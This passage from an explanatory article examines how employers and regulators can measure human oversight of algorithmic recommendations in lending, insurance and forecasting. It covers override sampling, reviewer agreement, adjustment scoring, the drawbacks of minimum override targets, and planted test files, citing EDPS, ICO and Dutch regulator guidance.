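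This score needs only a sample of overrides, because a person who agrees with the model does no better or worse than it. The employer also needs a sample of agreements to find the errors that everyone missed. It is hard to compare individuals on these errors. About 9% of B's agreements and 15% of A's were wrong, and a reviewer would need roughly 400 files from each to tell those rates apart with confidence. Ten agreements from each of 40 underwriters would also make 400, enough to show how often the office as a whole accepts bad recommendations and in what kinds of case.

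If an employer combines both samples into one error count, it has to allow for the different share of cases each sample covers. A reviewer who checks 50 of B's 100 overrides and 50 of the 900 agreements is nine times as likely to find a given wrong override as a given wrong agreement. Each wrong override in the sample should therefore count as two mistakes and each wrong agreement as 18.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

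Review replaces the model with a reviewer's opinion as the standard of correctness. If reviewers are right 85% of the time, and equally accurate on correct and incorrect overrides, they will approve about 64% of B's overrides instead of 70%, and 36% of C's instead of 30%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 28, which 50 files are still just enough to detect. If reviewers are right only 70% of the time, the gap falls to 16 points and the two ranges overlap.

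An employer can estimate how reliable its reviewers are by giving some files to two of them. Reviewers who are each right 85% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, should agree on about 75% of files. If they agree less often, they are less accurate than that. More agreement is harder to interpret, because two people with the same training may make the same mistakes. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions, and that organisations document how often those people agree.

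At half an hour a file, reviewing 50 overrides and 50 agreements for each of 20 underwriters would take 1,000 hours, more than half of one person's working year. Staff can also make a file support their decision by leaving out facts that weigh against it. A reviewer who sees only the file cannot detect this, so the lender or insurer would need to check a few files with the applicant or the applicant's employer.

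In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) expects organisations to document how they sample decisions, how many they check and what error rate they will tolerate, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload.

### Measuring what an adjustment adds

Companies often let planners adjust statistical sales forecasts, and can then judge each adjustment by how much it changes the error. If the model forecasts 100 units, the planner raises this to 130 and the company sells 120, the adjustment reduces the error from 20 units to 10. If the company sells only 105, the adjustment increases the error from 5 units to 25.

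This measure gives a score of zero to a planner who never adjusts the model's output, which is fair if the model is good. An agreement measure would give the same planner the highest score.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, review several field studies of adjustments. According to their review, Fildes and colleagues found in 2009 that the effect on accuracy varied with the company and with the size and direction of the adjustment. An average across all adjustments can therefore hide which kinds help and which do harm. Suppose a planner makes 100 cuts that each reduce the error by four units on average, and 100 increases that each add three. She reduces total error by 100 units, but would reduce it by 400 if she made only the cuts.

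A field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also describe, shows the same pattern in profitability. Merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts overrode a decision tool's recommendations 71% of the time, and profitability fell by 5.8%. But their overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, where the tool had little history to learn from. An employer who saw only the overall figure might have ended discretion altogether, whereas the breakdown suggests keeping it for newer products.

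The measure works when the result doesn't depend on the adjustment, but in care reviews it can. If a reviewer changes 17 days to 20 and the patient goes home on day 20 because payment stops, the recorded stay is 20 days and the adjustment looks perfect. In lending, a refusal leaves no result to compare. The measure would be better suited to an insurer's estimates of what open claims will eventually cost, although an adjuster who also negotiates the settlement can steer it towards her own estimate.

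Staff can exploit a score that counts the share of adjustments that helped. A planner who expects sales well above the algorithm's forecast of 100 can raise it to 101, and the change will nearly always count as helpful. Scoring the total reduction in error gives such changes credit only for the small improvement they make.

### Using overrides to check the model

An employer can also study overrides only for signs that the model is wrong, without scoring individual staff. The EDPS likewise considers a system's design deficient if the system needs frequent intervention to work properly, and says the organisation should not put it into use until it has dealt with the risks.

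According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, an algorithm used in the online retailer Alibaba's warehouses recommended a box size for each order without considering whether the items would fold or compress, so workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes. Sun and colleagues changed the recommendation when they predicted that a worker was more likely than not to overrule it. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

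The time saved is a more useful result than the drop in overrides, since a company could reduce overrides simply by recommending whatever staff already do. Alibaba's workers also sometimes chose larger boxes, perhaps to save effort. A lender that copied the method without checking which overrides were right could build its underwriters' habits into the model, including any tendency to make exceptions mainly for white applicants.

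Staff may fear that someone will use the records against them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites research on Polish employment offices, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into profiles and staff could correct the result. Their handbook explained that the system recorded every change, and a trainer told some of them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Staff rarely made corrections. The authority warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question an algorithm, but says employers can help prevent this by how they conduct and explain it. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of earlier EDPS advice, likewise lists the ability to act without fear of repercussions.

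Under complete anonymity, people like C would go on making bad overrides, and an employer could not trace a dishonest underwriter's decisions. The ICO wants organisations to be able to recheck and overturn a rogue reviewer's decisions. A lender could keep the names but withhold them from the managers who write appraisals, and use blind review to find people like C.

### A minimum override rate

An employer worried about rubber-stamping might instead require staff to override at least, say, 5% of recommendations. The worry makes some sense, and the technology vendor iCentric calls a team with no overrides over many months "a governance red flag". The employer might also hope that a steady number of overrides would prove to a court that people were really making the decisions.

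Suppose employee A has to override 50 of 1,000 recommendations and picks them at random to save time. The model is right in 85% of cases, so seven or eight of the overrides correct a mistake and the rest introduce one. A's accuracy falls from 85% to 81.5%, but the employer can cite the overrides as proof of human review.

A careful loan officer could meet a target for overrides by approving an applicant one point below the cut-off and refusing another one point above it. The lender's expected losses would barely change, but the second applicant would be refused a loan only to help the officer meet the target. Where the algorithm recommends an amount, the officer could record an override by cutting a $10,000 loan to $9,900.

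The target also becomes more harmful as the model improves. If the model were right in 98% of cases, 1,000 recommendations would contain only 20 errors. Even someone who found all 20 would have to override 30 correct recommendations to reach the 5% target.

Regulators have asked organisations to monitor override rates but have not set a minimum. The EDPS lists override frequency and error detection rate as possible performance indicators for oversight, in a checklist meant for self-assessment and not as a test of legal compliance. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls a count of rejected outputs a "starting point for further investigation". *Better decision-making with AI*, which announced the regulator's final guidance in July 2025, gives loan applications as one example of where such rules matter. The ICO asks organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them.

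Financial regulators have also called for human oversight. JFSC's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (2026) mentions oversight of higher-impact decisions and challenge of model outputs, and Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) lists human oversight among the controls that Singapore's regulator has proposed. Neither covers how a lender should interpret an override rate. If a bank added a minimum to the maximum override rate that the European Banking Authority asks for, and applied both to individual underwriters, they would have to meet a target range regardless of what was in their files.

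A minimum would also be poor legal evidence. In March 2026 the UK regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on when a decision counts as fully automated, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, a law firm's summary, explains that the organisation must assess human involvement for every decision about a person and that occasional spot checks are not sufficient. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from recruitment, in which a manager weighs up the successful candidate's answers but rejects another with one click because of a low score. An average across both candidates would not show how the manager made the rejection.

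Planting known errors tests more directly whether staff read the files. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the ICO call this mystery shopping. A lender might add five invented applications, each with an obvious mistake, such as a monthly income entered as an annual one. Someone who normally catches 80% of such mistakes has a 3 in 10,000 chance of missing all five, so anyone who misses them all is almost certainly not reading carefully.

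The EDPS recommends such exercises only where they won't affect real people or impair staff performance. Colleagues may also warn one another about the test files. The method detects automation bias better than it detects deference, because an underwriter who can safely reject an application with an obvious typing error may still be afraid to approve one based on a doctor's letter.
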